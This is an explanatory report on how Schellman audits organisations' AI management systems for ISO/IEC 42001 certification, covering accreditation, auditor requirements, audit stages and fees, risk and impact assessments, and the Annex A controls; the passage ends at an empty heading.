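# How Schellman audits AI management systems for ISO/IEC 42001 certification

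## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cover, and what allows Schellman to issue one?

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages artificial intelligence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. Any organisation that builds, sells or uses AI may follow it. An organisation that wants outside confirmation that it meets the standard can hire an audit firm, which issues a certificate valid for three years if the organisation passes. Schellman, an American accounting and audit firm that specialises in technology and security, is one such firm. Its clients include Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Oracle.

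The standard is one of a family called management system standards, which Parker, in *ISO/IEC 42001*, describes as setting out the processes an organisation needs to follow to meet its objectives. A product standard for ladders might set the load a rung must bear, whereas a management system standard for a ladder maker would cover who is responsible for testing rungs, how the company decides what load is enough, and what it does after a rung breaks. The best-known management system standards are ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. Many of them share one structure and much of their vocabulary, which ISO says helps organisations that want a single system to satisfy two or more standards.

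An ISO/IEC 42001 audit covers an organisation's AI management system (AIMS), meaning the policies, roles, processes and records by which the organisation governs the AI it develops, provides or uses.

### What the standard requires, and what it leaves alone

Clauses 1 to 3 deal with preliminaries such as terms and definitions. The requirements are in Clauses 4 to 10, which Sajewski (2024), in *What Are the ISO 42001 Requirements?*, sets out for Schellman's prospective clients:

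- Clause 4, context: the organisation decides what its AIMS will cover and identifies the people with a stake in it, such as customers, suppliers, employees and regulators. It must also decide whether climate change is relevant, and write down the answer either way.
- Clause 5, leadership: top management commits itself to the AIMS, adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
- Clause 6, planning: the organisation sets objectives for its AI and assesses the risks. It also carries out an AI system impact assessment, which looks at how a system could affect individuals, groups and society. This goes a step beyond the older ISO standards.
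- Clause 7, support: the AIMS needs money, competent people and controlled documents, and staff need to know that the AI policy exists.
- Clause 8, operation: the organisation puts its plans into practice, and repeats the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals or after a significant change.
- Clause 9, performance evaluation: the organisation measures how the AIMS is doing, has impartial people audit it internally, and puts the results before top management.
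- Clause 10, improvement: the organisation corrects its failures to meet requirements, looks for their causes and keeps improving the system.

Annex A adds a reference list of controls, meaning specific measures against AI risks. Schellman's *ISO 42001* (2025) counts 38 of them under nine objectives. The firm's later *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* (Manimbo and Sigman, 2026) explains that the organisation selects and tailors the controls that apply to it and justifies the selection in a document called the Statement of Applicability. The 2025 text is less exact, describing compliance with the controls as a requirement for certification, as if all 38 were compulsory.

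Manimbo (2026), who leads Schellman's AI and ISO services, writes in *Understanding ISO 42001* that the standard does not regulate AI outputs or mandate particular technical approaches. It sets no maximum error rate and requires no test for bias. Manimbo defends this design by arguing that many AI failures come from organisational weaknesses, such as unclear accountability or a lack of monitoring, and not from algorithms alone. That is plausible, but the design lets each organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies with very different tolerance for error can both hold certificates.

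Canada's accreditation body encountered the same limit when it piloted the standard. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reports that one lesson was that ISO/IEC 42001 is general by design. For higher-risk uses, the accreditation body recommends pairing it with a sector-specific scheme that adds testable criteria, as food safety programmes do.

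The standard's generality also explains an apparent disagreement inside Schellman about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Avani Desai, the firm's chief executive, said in Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog* that none of the existing frameworks discuss agentic AI. Manimbo writes that the standard directly addresses the risks of such systems, because it requires boundaries on use, human oversight for riskier applications and a way to escalate problems. Both can be right, because an auditor can apply those general requirements to an agent even though none was written specifically for agents.

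### Roles, scope and the certificate itself

An organisation seeking certification first works out its role. An AI producer builds AI systems or models, as a company that trains a language model does. An AI provider offers them to others, as a firm does when it sells a customer-service tool built on that model. An AI user relies on systems that others have built, as a bank does when it answers its customers with that tool. One organisation can hold several roles at once. Because the labels vary slightly between documents, it is safer to look at what a company does than at the word it uses. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* groups developers with providers, while Manimbo and Sigman group them with producers.

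The role matters because each one carries different duties. According to Schellman, producers are responsible for the quality and behaviour of the components they develop. Providers must make sure that their producers are trustworthy and tell downstream users what a model can and cannot do. For users, Schellman focuses on the particular application. Its concerns are whether staff rely too heavily on the system, whether the system discriminates in areas such as lending or hiring, and how little the supplier discloses. A certificate that covers a bank as a user therefore gives no assurance about how the model was trained.

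The second choice is the scope, the part of the organisation and the AI systems that the AIMS covers. Organisations can set it as they see fit, according to Manimbo, but two standards for certification bodies (the firms that audit and certify) limit that freedom. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to firms that certify any kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for AI. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist that India's accreditation board, NABCB, uses for applicants, reproduces much of the text of both. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certification body must make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The client's risk assessment must also address services that cross the scope's boundary, such as a shared database or an outsourced function. A company can therefore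 leave a product out of its scope, but if it includes the product, it must also include the processes that matter to the product's risks.

Schellman certifies what Manimbo and Sigman call "a very explicit scope", which names the organisation's role, the function that the AI supports, and the systems and components covered. The auditors gather evidence only within that scope, so they have no basis for an opinion on anything outside it. The rules that NABCB reproduces also require the certification body to have an enforceable agreement that forbids its clients from implying that a certificate covers more than its scope. The certificate must identify the version of the Statement of Applicability it is based on, and must carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

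A certificate can cover only part of a company. According to Oracle's announcement of its own certification, Schellman Compliance, LLC, the legal entity that issues Schellman's certificates, certified five separate AIMS at Oracle rather than the company as a whole. The one for Oracle Health Services covers Oracle as an AI provider and AI producer. Another covers AI services on Oracle's cloud, including Generative AI, Speech and Vision. A hospital that buys from Oracle Health would learn little from the cloud certification and would need to check the one for Oracle Health Services.

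A supplier's certificate does not cover its customers either. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, which also names Schellman as the certifier, states that customers are not automatically certified by association. Anthropic (2025) gives less detail than Oracle's announcement. It names Schellman as the issuer but does not list systems or roles, and refers readers to the certificate on Anthropic's Trust Center.

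A certificate also does not, by itself, establish compliance with the EU AI Act. Schellman says so in its guidance, and a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit". European standards bodies have been drafting a different standard, prEN 18286, to support Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system. *Building EU AI Act Compliance with prEN 18286 and ISO 42001* (Aulbach, 2026) described prEN 18286 in April 2026 as a draft that had no established route to certification and was expected to be published late that year. The two standards have a similar structure, so work done for ISO/IEC 42001 helps a company prepare for prEN 18286, but it does not fulfil the company's legal duty under the Act.

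### Who checks the certifier

A buyer who reads a certificate has usually seen nothing of the audit behind it, and has to trust the certification body that issued it. Accreditation supports that trust: an accreditation body examines the certification body, which in turn examines the client. In the United States, the accreditation body for this work is the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). ANAB and other accreditation bodies recognise one another's work through a global association, the International Accreditation Forum.

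ANAB's *Management Systems Accreditation Manual* (2021) describes how ANAB assesses certification bodies. ANAB announces each application publicly and takes comments for 30 days. Its assessors examine the applicant's documents and visit its offices to see whether it follows its own procedures. They also sit in on entire audits, with one assessor for each auditor on the team. After accreditation, ANAB continues to assess offices and witness audits at least once a year, in a cycle of no more than five years. If a client refuses to let ANAB watch its audit, the certification body must remove ANAB's symbol from the client's certification or withdraw the certification. ANAB sees only a sample of audits and relies on the procedures it inspected at the office for the rest.

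ANAB opened its accreditation programme for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2024. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*, written when a few applicants were nearing the end of the process, reports that 15 certification bodies had applied. Schellman worked toward accreditation from the beginning of February to late September. According to Accounting Today, ANAB first watched the firm audit Evisort, which sells AI software for managing contracts. Over several rounds, ANAB gave feedback and Schellman adjusted its methods. Schellman then repeated the exercise with StackAware, which advises companies on AI risk, and ANAB finally visited the firm to examine its policies and procedures.

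These were favourable test cases. StackAware worked in the field, and Evisort already had management systems for security and privacy to build on. Schellman's *Client Journey* (2024) adds that Evisort's senior managers came to the meetings well prepared. The witnessed audits gave ANAB evidence that Schellman could audit a willing and organised client, but less evidence of how the firm would handle an unwilling or disorganised one.

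Desai told Accounting Today that the certification process at first required companies to make their algorithms transparent, which few would accept because algorithms are often trade secrets. Schellman objected and ANAB eventually agreed, though this left open how an auditor could account for bias or false outputs without seeing proprietary material. The story comes only from Schellman's side. Under a procedure since introduced in ISO/IEC 42006, which NABCB quotes, the certification body asks the client before the audit whether it will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors cannot do an adequate job without the material, the audit cannot take place until the client arranges access.

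Schellman (2024) announced the accreditation on 24 September 2024, calling itself the first ISO/IEC 42001 certification body accredited by ANAB. It had already signed 26 contracts for the service. The claim to be first applies only to ANAB accreditation. ANAB has since accredited competitors including DEKRA (2025), DQS (2026) and BSI (2026), and BSI already held British and Dutch accreditation by then.

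Unaccredited certificates are also on the market. Schellman complains of one organisation that claimed to be the first certified against ISO/IEC 42001 before the final draft was out. Jose Costa of MHM Advisory, the first firm Canada accredited for this standard, gave Sartoretto a similar warning about cheap, unaccredited offers. Both firms compete with the sellers they criticise, but accreditation does make a difference. An unaccredited firm may audit carefully, but no independent body has checked its competence or impartiality, so a reader of the certificate cannot tell whether it did. ANAB publishes a directory of the bodies it has accredited, and Schellman's *ISO Business Policy* points to a public directory for checking the status of its clients' certificates.

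### What the auditors have to know

ISO/IEC 17021-1, which Schellman says it follows, requires any certification body to be impartial, use competent people and take responsibility for its own decisions. ISO (2025) explains that ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements to that standard. ISO/IEC 42006 came out ten months after Schellman was accredited, but ANAB now lists it among its requirements, so firms accredited in 2024 have to meet it too.

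The most concrete additions concern the auditors themselves. According to the text in NABCB's checklist, each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to university level;
- four or more years of full-time work in IT or data protection, plus a minimum of one year of work connected with AI;
- at least 24 hours of training that included AIMS audits and audit management;
- auditing experience from the last five years, amounting to at least ten audit days or three management system audits.

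One year of AI-related work is a low bar for someone who may have to question a large AI developer's engineers. The rules partly make up for this by setting requirements for the team as a whole. Together, its members must know every control in Annex A and how organisations implement it, the legal obligations that apply to AI, and subjects such as machine learning, risk and impact assessment, data quality and bias. They must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the responsible part of the AIMS. The expertise needed depends on the client, so a team fit to audit fraud detection at a bank may not be fit to audit image recognition in a hospital. Technical experts can advise the team but cannot act as auditors.

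The team leader needs experience of all stages of at least three audits, gained under someone who has already conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Because such people were bound to be scarce for a standard less than two years old, experience of three ISO/IEC 27001 audits can replace experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits until the end of 2027. A person whose audit experience is in information security may therefore lead an AI audit. The colleagues who review the team's report before the firm decides on the certificate must meet the same education, work experience and training criteria as the auditors.

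## How does an engagement run, from readiness work to recertification?

*From Advisory to Audit* (Sigman and Miller, 2025) divides the work toward an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate into eight steps, five of which come before the certification audit. Joe Sigman manages AI assessments at Schellman, and Sawyer Miller works for risk3sixty, a consultancy that prepares companies for certification. In those five steps, the client settles its scope and role, compares its practice with the standard, designs its AIMS, puts it into use and audits it internally. The client can use its own staff for this work or hire a consultant. *How to Prepare for ISO 42001 Certification* (Manimbo, 2025) notes that clients who hire a consultant still own the AIMS and are responsible for how well it works.

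Clause 9 requires an internal audit, in which the auditor reads records and interviews staff. The organisation then corrects any problems the audit finds. If no employee is both competent and independent of the work being audited, the organisation can bring in an outside auditor other than Schellman.

Sigman and Miller write that the client must complete an internal audit before Stage 1. Schellman's *ISO Certification Services Processes* is less strict, stating only that Stage 1 auditors evaluate whether the client is planning and performing internal audits. That document is undated and names four other ISO standards but not ISO/IEC 42001. Most of its procedures should still apply to ISO/IEC 42001, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs audits against all five standards, but a client is safer following Sigman and Miller's newer guide on internal audits.

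### The optional gap assessment

A client that is unsure of its readiness can pay Schellman for a gap assessment, which the firm also calls a readiness assessment. According to Schellman's *Should You Get an ISO/IEC 42001 Gap Assessment?* (2024), the assessors review the client's documents, governance structures and controls, and the context of its AI systems, then report where the organisation meets the requirements and where it may fall short. Schellman provides no advice or implementation help under this service, so the client must close the gaps itself. According to Manimbo's *ISO Certifications* (2025), Schellman can tell a client whether it meets a requirement, but cannot draft its policies, perform its risk assessment or internal audit, or implement its controls.

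The limit exists because a firm that helped build an AIMS and then audited it would be judging its own work. ISO/IEC 42006, in the text that NABCB reproduces, bars a certification body from consulting for its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. The body may not recommend specific solutions, and it may not carry out a client's internal audit, even if it calls the work an inspection or an assessment. It may do preliminary work solely to determine the scope of the audit and the client's readiness for it. It must not conduct this work as an audit or use it to justify shortening the certification audit.

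Schellman's description fits the permitted kind of work, though an actual gap assessment might not. Suppose a company sells a hiring tool, and its impact assessment considers job applicants but ignores effects on society. An assessor who reports that the requirement is unmet, and why, is assessing readiness, but one who also supplies a template or names a product to buy is recommending a solution.

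Very thorough testing creates a different risk, which is that a client short of time may be tempted to file the readiness assessment as an internal audit. The work looks much like one if the assessors sample records, interview staff and grade their findings clause by clause. Sigman and Miller describe the readiness assessment as a "mock review", which is closer to an audit than the diagnostic exercise described on Schellman's page.

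Manimbo lists Schellman's familiarity with a client from other audit and compliance work among the factors that affect the price. Schellman could charge less after a gap assessment, but could not use the assessment to justify fewer audit days, because the rule concerns time. There is no known finding that the firm has broken any of these rules.

Schellman also promotes the gap assessment as an early way for a company to reassure its customers. Those customers should give it little weight, because a company can commission an assessment without fixing any of the gaps it finds.

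### Guides written with a consultancy

ISO/IEC 17021-1 also restricts advertising. A certification body may not market its services as linked with those of a management system consultancy, or imply that hiring a particular consultancy would make certification simpler, easier, faster or cheaper.

Schellman has published two guides with risk3sixty, which implements AI management systems and performs internal audits. The first, from April 2025, ends with the statement that "Schellman and risk3sixty can help". The second, by Sigman and Miller, names risk3sixty as an example of an implementation partner. It refers readers to risk3sixty for advice and to Schellman for the audit, and risk3sixty republished the guide on its own site.

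Both guides end by inviting readers to contact the two firms, so a reader could reasonably conclude that risk3sixty is the consultancy Schellman prefers. However, neither guide promises risk3sixty's clients an easier or cheaper audit, the second separates the two firms' roles, and firms can explain a process together without marketing it together. An accreditation body would have to decide whether the guides amount to linked marketing, and none is known to have found a breach. Because a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists marketing among the possible sources of threats to impartiality, Schellman should at least have assessed the arrangement and recorded how it manages any risk.

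Schellman's process document rules out certifying any company that has received management system consultancy in the previous two years. Taken literally, this would exclude risk3sixty's recent clients. Schellman presumably means only consultancy from firms that have a relationship with the certification body, since ISO/IEC 17021-1 limits its recommendation of a two-year gap to those cases.

### Application and Stage 1

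The engagement starts with a questionnaire about the client's scope, size, locations, outsourced work and use of consultants. Schellman checks for conflicts of interest and decides whether it is competent to do the audit. If it accepts the client, the two sign a contract, and Schellman sends an audit plan with the dates, the planned tests and the auditors' names. The client can object to an auditor, and Schellman must change the team if the objection is valid.

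Schellman cannot set the length of the audit freely. NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria for Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) directs certification bodies to use Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 to calculate audit time for AI producers, providers, users and organisations with several roles. Complexity, the number of sites and the results of earlier audits also affect the total. The certification body can divide this time among its auditors but cannot reduce it, so two auditors might finish six days' work in three days.

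In Stage 1, the auditors judge whether the design of the AIMS meets the standard and whether the client is ready for the longer Stage 2 audit. Stage 1 usually takes one or two days (Tamura, 2025, *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*). The auditors read the scope, the required policies, the methods for risk and impact assessment, and the Statement of Applicability. They also meet the people responsible for the AIMS. After a closing meeting, Schellman issues a written report.

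Any weakness the auditors find in Stage 1 is an area of concern. Manimbo states that Schellman issues no nonconformities in this stage. The overview in Schellman's process document describes Stage 1 as identifying nonconformities, but the detailed section later in the document uses "areas of concern", as ISO/IEC 17021-1 does. The client can therefore fix a faulty risk method before Stage 2 without receiving a formal nonconformity for it.

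Before starting Stage 2, Schellman must review the Stage 1 report and confirm that the Stage 2 team has the right competence. Serious areas of concern can delay or cancel Stage 2.

Tamura says Stage 1 and Stage 2 are usually 4 to 12 weeks apart, with a maximum of six months, after which the auditors may have to repeat Stage 1. Schellman's service page, *ISO Certifications*, gives one to three months. The process document allows up to nine months. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires only that the certification body consider how long the client needs to resolve its areas of concern, and sets no figure. The six-month maximum is the better one for an ISO/IEC 42001 client to plan around, because Tamura is writing about that standard.

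### Stage 2 and its findings

In Stage 2, the auditors check whether the AIMS works in practice and whether the client follows its own policies. They interview staff, observe processes and collect records. According to Manimbo, they concentrate on Clauses 8 to 10, check that the client has resolved its areas of concern, and examine how it has implemented the applicable controls. Tamura adds that the initial audit covers every Annex A control in scope. However, the auditors see only a sample of the evidence for each control, and they must tell the client at the closing meeting that this leaves some uncertainty.

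Schellman's published durations differ. Tamura gives "3-9+ days", while Manimbo and the April 2025 guide give one to three weeks. Most likely, Tamura counts days of audit work and the others count calendar time. Nine working days take one auditor almost two weeks, and gaps between interviews could extend that to three. None of the guides explains its unit, so a client should ask for both the number of audit days and the dates.

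Schellman's *What to Do When You Have an ISO-Related Nonconformities* (2022) explains how the firm grades its findings:

- A major nonconformity affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. A company with no process at all for AI system impact assessments would probably receive one.
- A minor nonconformity is a lapse in a process that exists, as when the company assessed nine of its systems and forgot the tenth. Several minor nonconformities against one requirement can add up to a major one.
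- An opportunity for improvement is a weakness that could lead to a more serious finding later. The client may choose not to act on it.

Schellman presents all three as types of nonconformity, but an opportunity for improvement is not one. ISO/IEC 17021-1 prohibits auditors from recording a nonconformity as an opportunity for improvement, because the client could then leave it uncorrected.

The auditors explain the evidence for each nonconformity but must not suggest its cause or solution. The client works those out and responds by Schellman's deadlines, which run from the close of the audit:

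| What the client provides | Minor nonconformity | Major nonconformity |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective action plan, with the root cause | 14 days | 14 days |
| Evidence of correction | 30 days | 30 days |
| Evidence of remediation | By the next audit | 60 days |

Correction fixes the immediate problem, and remediation removes its cause. The company that forgot to assess its tenth system would correct the lapse by assessing that system. To remediate it, the company might change its release process so that nobody can launch a system without an assessment.

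According to its article on nonconformities, Schellman requires only the client's plan and evidence of correction before it issues a certificate. This falls short of ISO/IEC 17021-1 for a major nonconformity, because the certification body must verify both the correction and the corrective action before it decides on certification. Schellman's process document includes this requirement. If the certification body cannot verify both within six months of the end of Stage 2, it must conduct Stage 2 again before recommending certification. For a minor nonconformity, Schellman asks for more than the standard, which requires only an accepted plan.

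### Who makes the decision

The lead auditor recommends whether to certify, but someone who took no part in the audit decides. At Schellman, this person reviews the audit report and the client's response to any nonconformities, then accepts or rejects the recommendation. The firm then does a quality review before releasing the certificate. Separating these roles guards against an auditor who has grown too close to a client, but the decision maker still works for the firm the client pays. Schellman also has an independent impartiality committee to oversee its certification work.

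Schellman promises a decision within four weeks of the end of Stage 2, which is realistic for a client that has no nonconformities or responds to them quickly. A client that takes the full 30 days to prove a correction will already have passed the four-week mark, and a major nonconformity, with 60 days for remediation, can take longer still.

A client that disagrees with the result can appeal. Schellman acknowledges the appeal within five business days, reports progress at least monthly, and assigns it to people who neither performed the audit nor made the decision. If the two sides still disagree, the client can take the matter to the accreditation body.

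### Surveillance between full audits

The client must pass surveillance audits to keep its certificate for the full three years. The first must take place within 12 months of the certification decision, and another must follow in the next calendar year. The auditors look at internal audits, management review, complaints, earlier nonconformities, changes to the AIMS and how the client advertises its certificate. They usually test only a sample of the Annex A controls, so a control that passed in Stage 2 may not be tested again until recertification.

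Tamura writes that a surveillance audit takes a third as long as the initial audit, but gives its length as two to five days or more. That is closer to half, since her figures for Stages 1 and 2 add up to between 4 and 11 days. Manimbo allows one to two weeks for surveillance, which is probably calendar time again.

The decision after a surveillance audit can be less independent than the initial certification decision. ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows the certification body to maintain a certificate based solely on the lead auditor's positive conclusion, unless a major nonconformity or similar problem requires a separate review.

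The client must tell Schellman about any major change to its AIMS without delay, rather than wait for the next annual audit. Schellman can respond with an extra audit at short notice. If the client persistently fails to meet the requirements or refuses an audit, Schellman suspends the certificate, which makes it temporarily invalid, and shows the suspension in its public directory. If the client does not resolve the problem in time, Schellman can withdraw the certificate or reduce its scope.

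### Recertification, and what "year 4" means

Recertification is another full audit, covering Clauses 4 to 10 and all applicable controls. Schellman normally does it in one stage, but may add a Stage 1 if the client, its AIMS or the law has changed significantly.

Manimbo and the April 2025 guide place the recertification audit in year 4, while ISO/IEC 17021-1 places it in the third year, before the certificate expires. Both can be right, because Manimbo counts the year of the initial audit as Year 1. If Schellman certifies a company in April 2027, the surveillance audits fall in 2028 and 2029, and an audit in early 2030 falls in Manimbo's Year 4 but in the certificate's third year. A client that took "year 4" to mean the fourth year after certification would schedule the audit too late, since the certificate expires in April 2030. The service page's wording, "End of Year 3", is less likely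 to cause that mistake.

Schellman recommends in its process document that clients start recertification within 32 months of certification. In this example, that means by December 2029, which leaves four months to correct any problems before the certificate expires. If the certificate expires before recertification is finished, Schellman can restore it within six months once the client completes the outstanding work. After those six months, the client needs at least a new Stage 2 audit.

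### One cycle in days and dollars

Suppose the company certified in April 2027 sells a customer-service assistant, and its initial audit takes eight days. In February 2025, Schellman priced the first year of ISO/IEC 42001 certification from the $20,000s to the $40,000s, and each surveillance year from $13,000 to $20,000 or more. The fees below are illustrative and fall near the middle of those ranges. The surveillance days follow Tamura's one-third rule, rounded up.

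| Audit | Date | Audit days | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | January 2027 | 2 | Included in Stage 2 fee |
| Stage 2 | March 2027 | 6 | $30,000 |
| First surveillance | March 2028 | 3 | $16,500 |
| Second surveillance | March 2029 | 3 | $16,500 |
| Total | | 14 | $63,000 |

The three years would cost about $46,000 at the bottom of the ranges and $80,000 or more at the top. Manimbo's figures from autumn 2025 are higher, at the low $30,000s to the mid $40,000s for the first year and the high $10,000s to the $20,000s for each surveillance year. They suggest a total of very roughly $70,000 to $90,000. But his figures cover ISO certifications in general, so they do not show that the price of ISO/IEC 42001 audits rose.

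In the example, a surveillance day costs $5,500 and a day of the initial audit costs $3,750. The surveillance day may cost more because planning and reporting don't shrink in proportion to the audit, or because surveillance actually takes more than a third of the initial audit's time, as Tamura's ranges imply. The totals leave out the gap assessment, any consultant or outside internal auditor, and the company's own staff time. They also leave out the recertification audit, for which Schellman's price guidance has no separate figure.

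## What do the auditors examine in the risk assessments, the Statement of Applicability and the controls?

The auditors examine a series of linked documents and records. The organisation works out how its AI could affect people, assesses the risks, decides how to treat them and lists the controls it chooses in the Statement of Applicability (SoA). The auditors then use records from daily work to check whether those controls operate.

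Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. Its impact assessment finds that the tool could push older applicants down the list. Its risk assessment rates how likely this is and how much harm it would do. The company decides to test every new version for age bias, lists that control in the SoA and keeps the test results. An auditor can trace from the harm to the test results, or from one result back to the harm. A serious risk with no control, or a control with no records, would be a likely finding.

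### Impact assessment and risk assessment

The full wording of ISO/IEC 42001 appears in India's identical national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The impact assessment in Clause 6.1.4 covers only how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse affect people and society. The AI risk assessment in Clause 6.1.2 also covers consequences for the organisation. For this assessment, the organisation judges how likely each risk is, assigns it a level, and compares that level with its own criteria for acceptable risk.

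In the hiring example, the unfair rejection of older applicants belongs in both assessments, but the cost of a lawsuit belongs only in the risk assessment. Manimbo and Sigman make this distinction less clear by including effects on the business in the impact assessment.

Manimbo expects an impact assessment to analyse at least:

- the system's features and purpose, including uses its makers did not intend;
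- the source, characteristics and quality of its data;
- the model, including its training, its foreseeable weaknesses and the metrics that validate its performance;
- the places and industries it will serve, any limits on its deployment, and the checks that come before release;
- the other parties involved, such as an outside developer, and how they divide responsibility;
- actual and potential benefits and harms, in areas such as privacy, safety and the environment;
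- failures, misuse and abuse.

He recommends ISO 42005, a guidance standard on impact assessments that includes a template.

Schellman expects an AI risk assessment to work much like one for information security. The organisation identifies its AI risks, evaluates what they could do to the business and its stakeholders, logs them in a risk register that it must show to the auditor, and keeps monitoring them. Under Clause 6.1.2, repeated assessments should also produce consistent, valid and comparable results. If one manager rates age bias in the hiring tool as minor and another rates it as severe, the company's criteria are probably too vague.

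Manimbo and Sigman want the impact assessment done first, because its results show which risks the organisation should evaluate and prioritise. A company that rates its risks before asking who its tool could harm might leave age bias out of its risk register.

The standard presents the steps in a different order, with risk assessment in Clause 6.1.2, risk treatment in 6.1.3 and impact assessment in 6.1.4. However, its introduction states that the requirements need not be implemented in the order they appear. Clause 6.1.4 requires the organisation to consider the results of the impact assessment in its risk assessment, so Schellman's order is the simplest way to comply. A company that began with its risk register could still conform if it revised the register after the impact assessment.

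### What StackAware decided

The fullest public example is StackAware, an AI risk consultancy that Schellman audited while seeking accreditation. *How to Assess and Treat AI Risks and Impacts with ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), which Schellman wrote with StackAware, describes the consultancy as a small company that relies heavily on OpenAI's models. StackAware's risk assessment covered cybersecurity and broader problems such as political bias and copyright infringement. One concern was unintended training, in which a supplier trains a model on a customer's confidential data and the model later repeats that data to someone else.

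The impact assessment covered effects outside the company. StackAware uses OpenAI's Whisper to turn speech into text, and it noted that transcription could give the public better access to proceedings such as trials. It also listed the danger of scammers or state-sponsored groups imitating officials' voices, even though Whisper does not generate voices. Under environmental effects, StackAware considered an estimate that training GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had evaporated 700,000 litres of fresh water. It also weighed the possible loss of whole occupations against its own shortage of staff.

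StackAware then treated its risks in four ways:

| Treatment | Risk | StackAware's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | OpenAI leaks one customer's data to another | StackAware lacked the leverage to negotiate a separate system, and judged the products worth the risk |
| Avoid | Model collapse, in which training on AI-generated material degrades a model | StackAware does not train the underlying model |
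| Transfer | Lawsuits over copyright | OpenAI's indemnity covers some of the cost |
| Mitigate | Unintended training on confidential data | Staff must opt out of training wherever possible, and StackAware pays for a version of ChatGPT that does not train on its inputs |

The table simplifies the treatments. StackAware avoided causing model collapse, but OpenAI could still cause it, and StackAware accepted that remaining risk. The indemnity shifts legal costs to OpenAI but doesn't help copyright owners. A company that looked only at its own losses could consider the problem solved, which is a good reason to assess effects on outsiders separately.

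The standard does not forbid StackAware from accepting the risk of a leak. Clause 6.1.3 requires the designated management to approve the treatment plan and the remaining risks, so an auditor can ask to see that approval and check the decision against StackAware's own criteria.

### From treatment to the Statement of Applicability

Under Clause 6.1.3, the organisation determines which controls it needs to carry out its risk treatment decisions, then compares them with Annex A to check that it has not left out any necessary ones. Manimbo instead suggests starting from Annex A, while allowing controls from other sources. Either route can work, but a company that starts from Annex A may end up with controls that it cannot connect to any risk.

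The SoA records the result. In a June 2026 guide to roles, Schellman calls it the auditors' primary starting point and tells clients to list even the Annex A controls they leave out. The standard allows clients to exclude a control because the risk assessment found it unnecessary, or because no law or other outside requirement calls for it. An employer that buys the hiring tool might exclude the control on responsible design and development because it builds no AI. The auditor would then want to know whether the employer's engineers had modified the tool.

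StackAware applied every Annex A control, so it had no exclusions to justify. This makes the SoA easier to write but the audit harder to pass, because the company needs evidence for each control it includes. StackAware also invites ethical hackers to report flaws in its networks and AI systems, a measure that isn't in Annex A. If a company relies on such a measure to treat a risk, the measure also belongs in the SoA.

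### The 38 controls

Schellman's June 2026 guide gives a total of 38 Annex A controls, but its counts for the nine domains add up to 27. The table compares those counts with the standard's, using the standard's numbering.

| Domain | What the controls cover | Standard | Schellman's guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | Writing an AI policy, aligning it with other policies and reviewing it | 3 | 3 |
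| A.3 Internal organisation | Responsibilities, and a way to report concerns | 2 | 2 |
| A.4 Resources | Records of the data, tools, computing and people behind a system | 5 | 2 |
| A.5 Impact assessment | The process, its records, and effects on individuals, groups and society | 4 | None |
| A.6 AI system life cycle | Design, requirements, testing, deployment, monitoring and event logs | 9 | 8 |
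| A.7 Data | Acquisition, quality, provenance and preparation | 5 | 2 |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | User documentation, reports of harm and notice of incidents | 4 | 2 |
| A.9 Use of AI | Processes and objectives for responsible use, and keeping to intended uses | 3 | 5 |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | Division of responsibilities, suppliers and customers' needs | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 38 | 27 |

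The guide has no domain for impact assessment, so it numbers the next five domains one too low, with the life cycle in A.5, data in A.6, information in A.7, use in A.8 and suppliers in A.9. It then gives customers a separate domain, A.10. Manimbo and Sigman correctly place third parties in A.10. A client that copied the guide's numbers into its SoA would mislabel much of it and might leave out the four impact assessment controls.

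The guide makes a bigger mistake when it cites A.8.4 as the control that requires human oversight. In the standard, A.8.4 requires a plan for telling users about incidents. No Annex A control is devoted to human oversight, which appears mainly in Annex B, the guidance on applying the controls. The guidance for A.9.3 suggests that human reviewers could check outputs and have authority to override the system's decisions. An organisation must consider this guidance but may adapt it.

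An auditor who asks for override records therefore relies largely on what the employer has decided to do. If the employer's treatment plan requires a recruiter to review every rejection, the auditor can expect records of those reviews. If the plan includes no human review, the auditor would have to ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable under the employer's own criteria.

### How the client's role changes the evidence

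Manimbo and Sigman expect almost every control to apply to every organisation, but to different extents. A company that builds AI might handle a task alone, share it with a supplier, or leave it to the supplier and exclude it from its own responsibilities. Control A.10.2 requires the organisation to make sure the parties involved have divided these responsibilities.

Control A.7.5, for example, requires a process for recording where data came from. The producer of the hiring model would need to show where it got the CVs it used for training and how it changed them. An employer using the finished tool has probably never seen those CVs, but it could document the applications it puts into the tool and keep whatever the supplier has disclosed about the training data.

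The focus of the assessments changes too. Schellman expects developers and providers to consider bias in the algorithm, the origin of training data, inputs designed to fool the model, changes in performance over time (drift), and gaps in their ability to explain the model's outputs. A user looks at its own application, so a bank could examine unfair loan refusals and a hospital using the same language model could examine delays in urgent care.

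### How the auditors get their evidence

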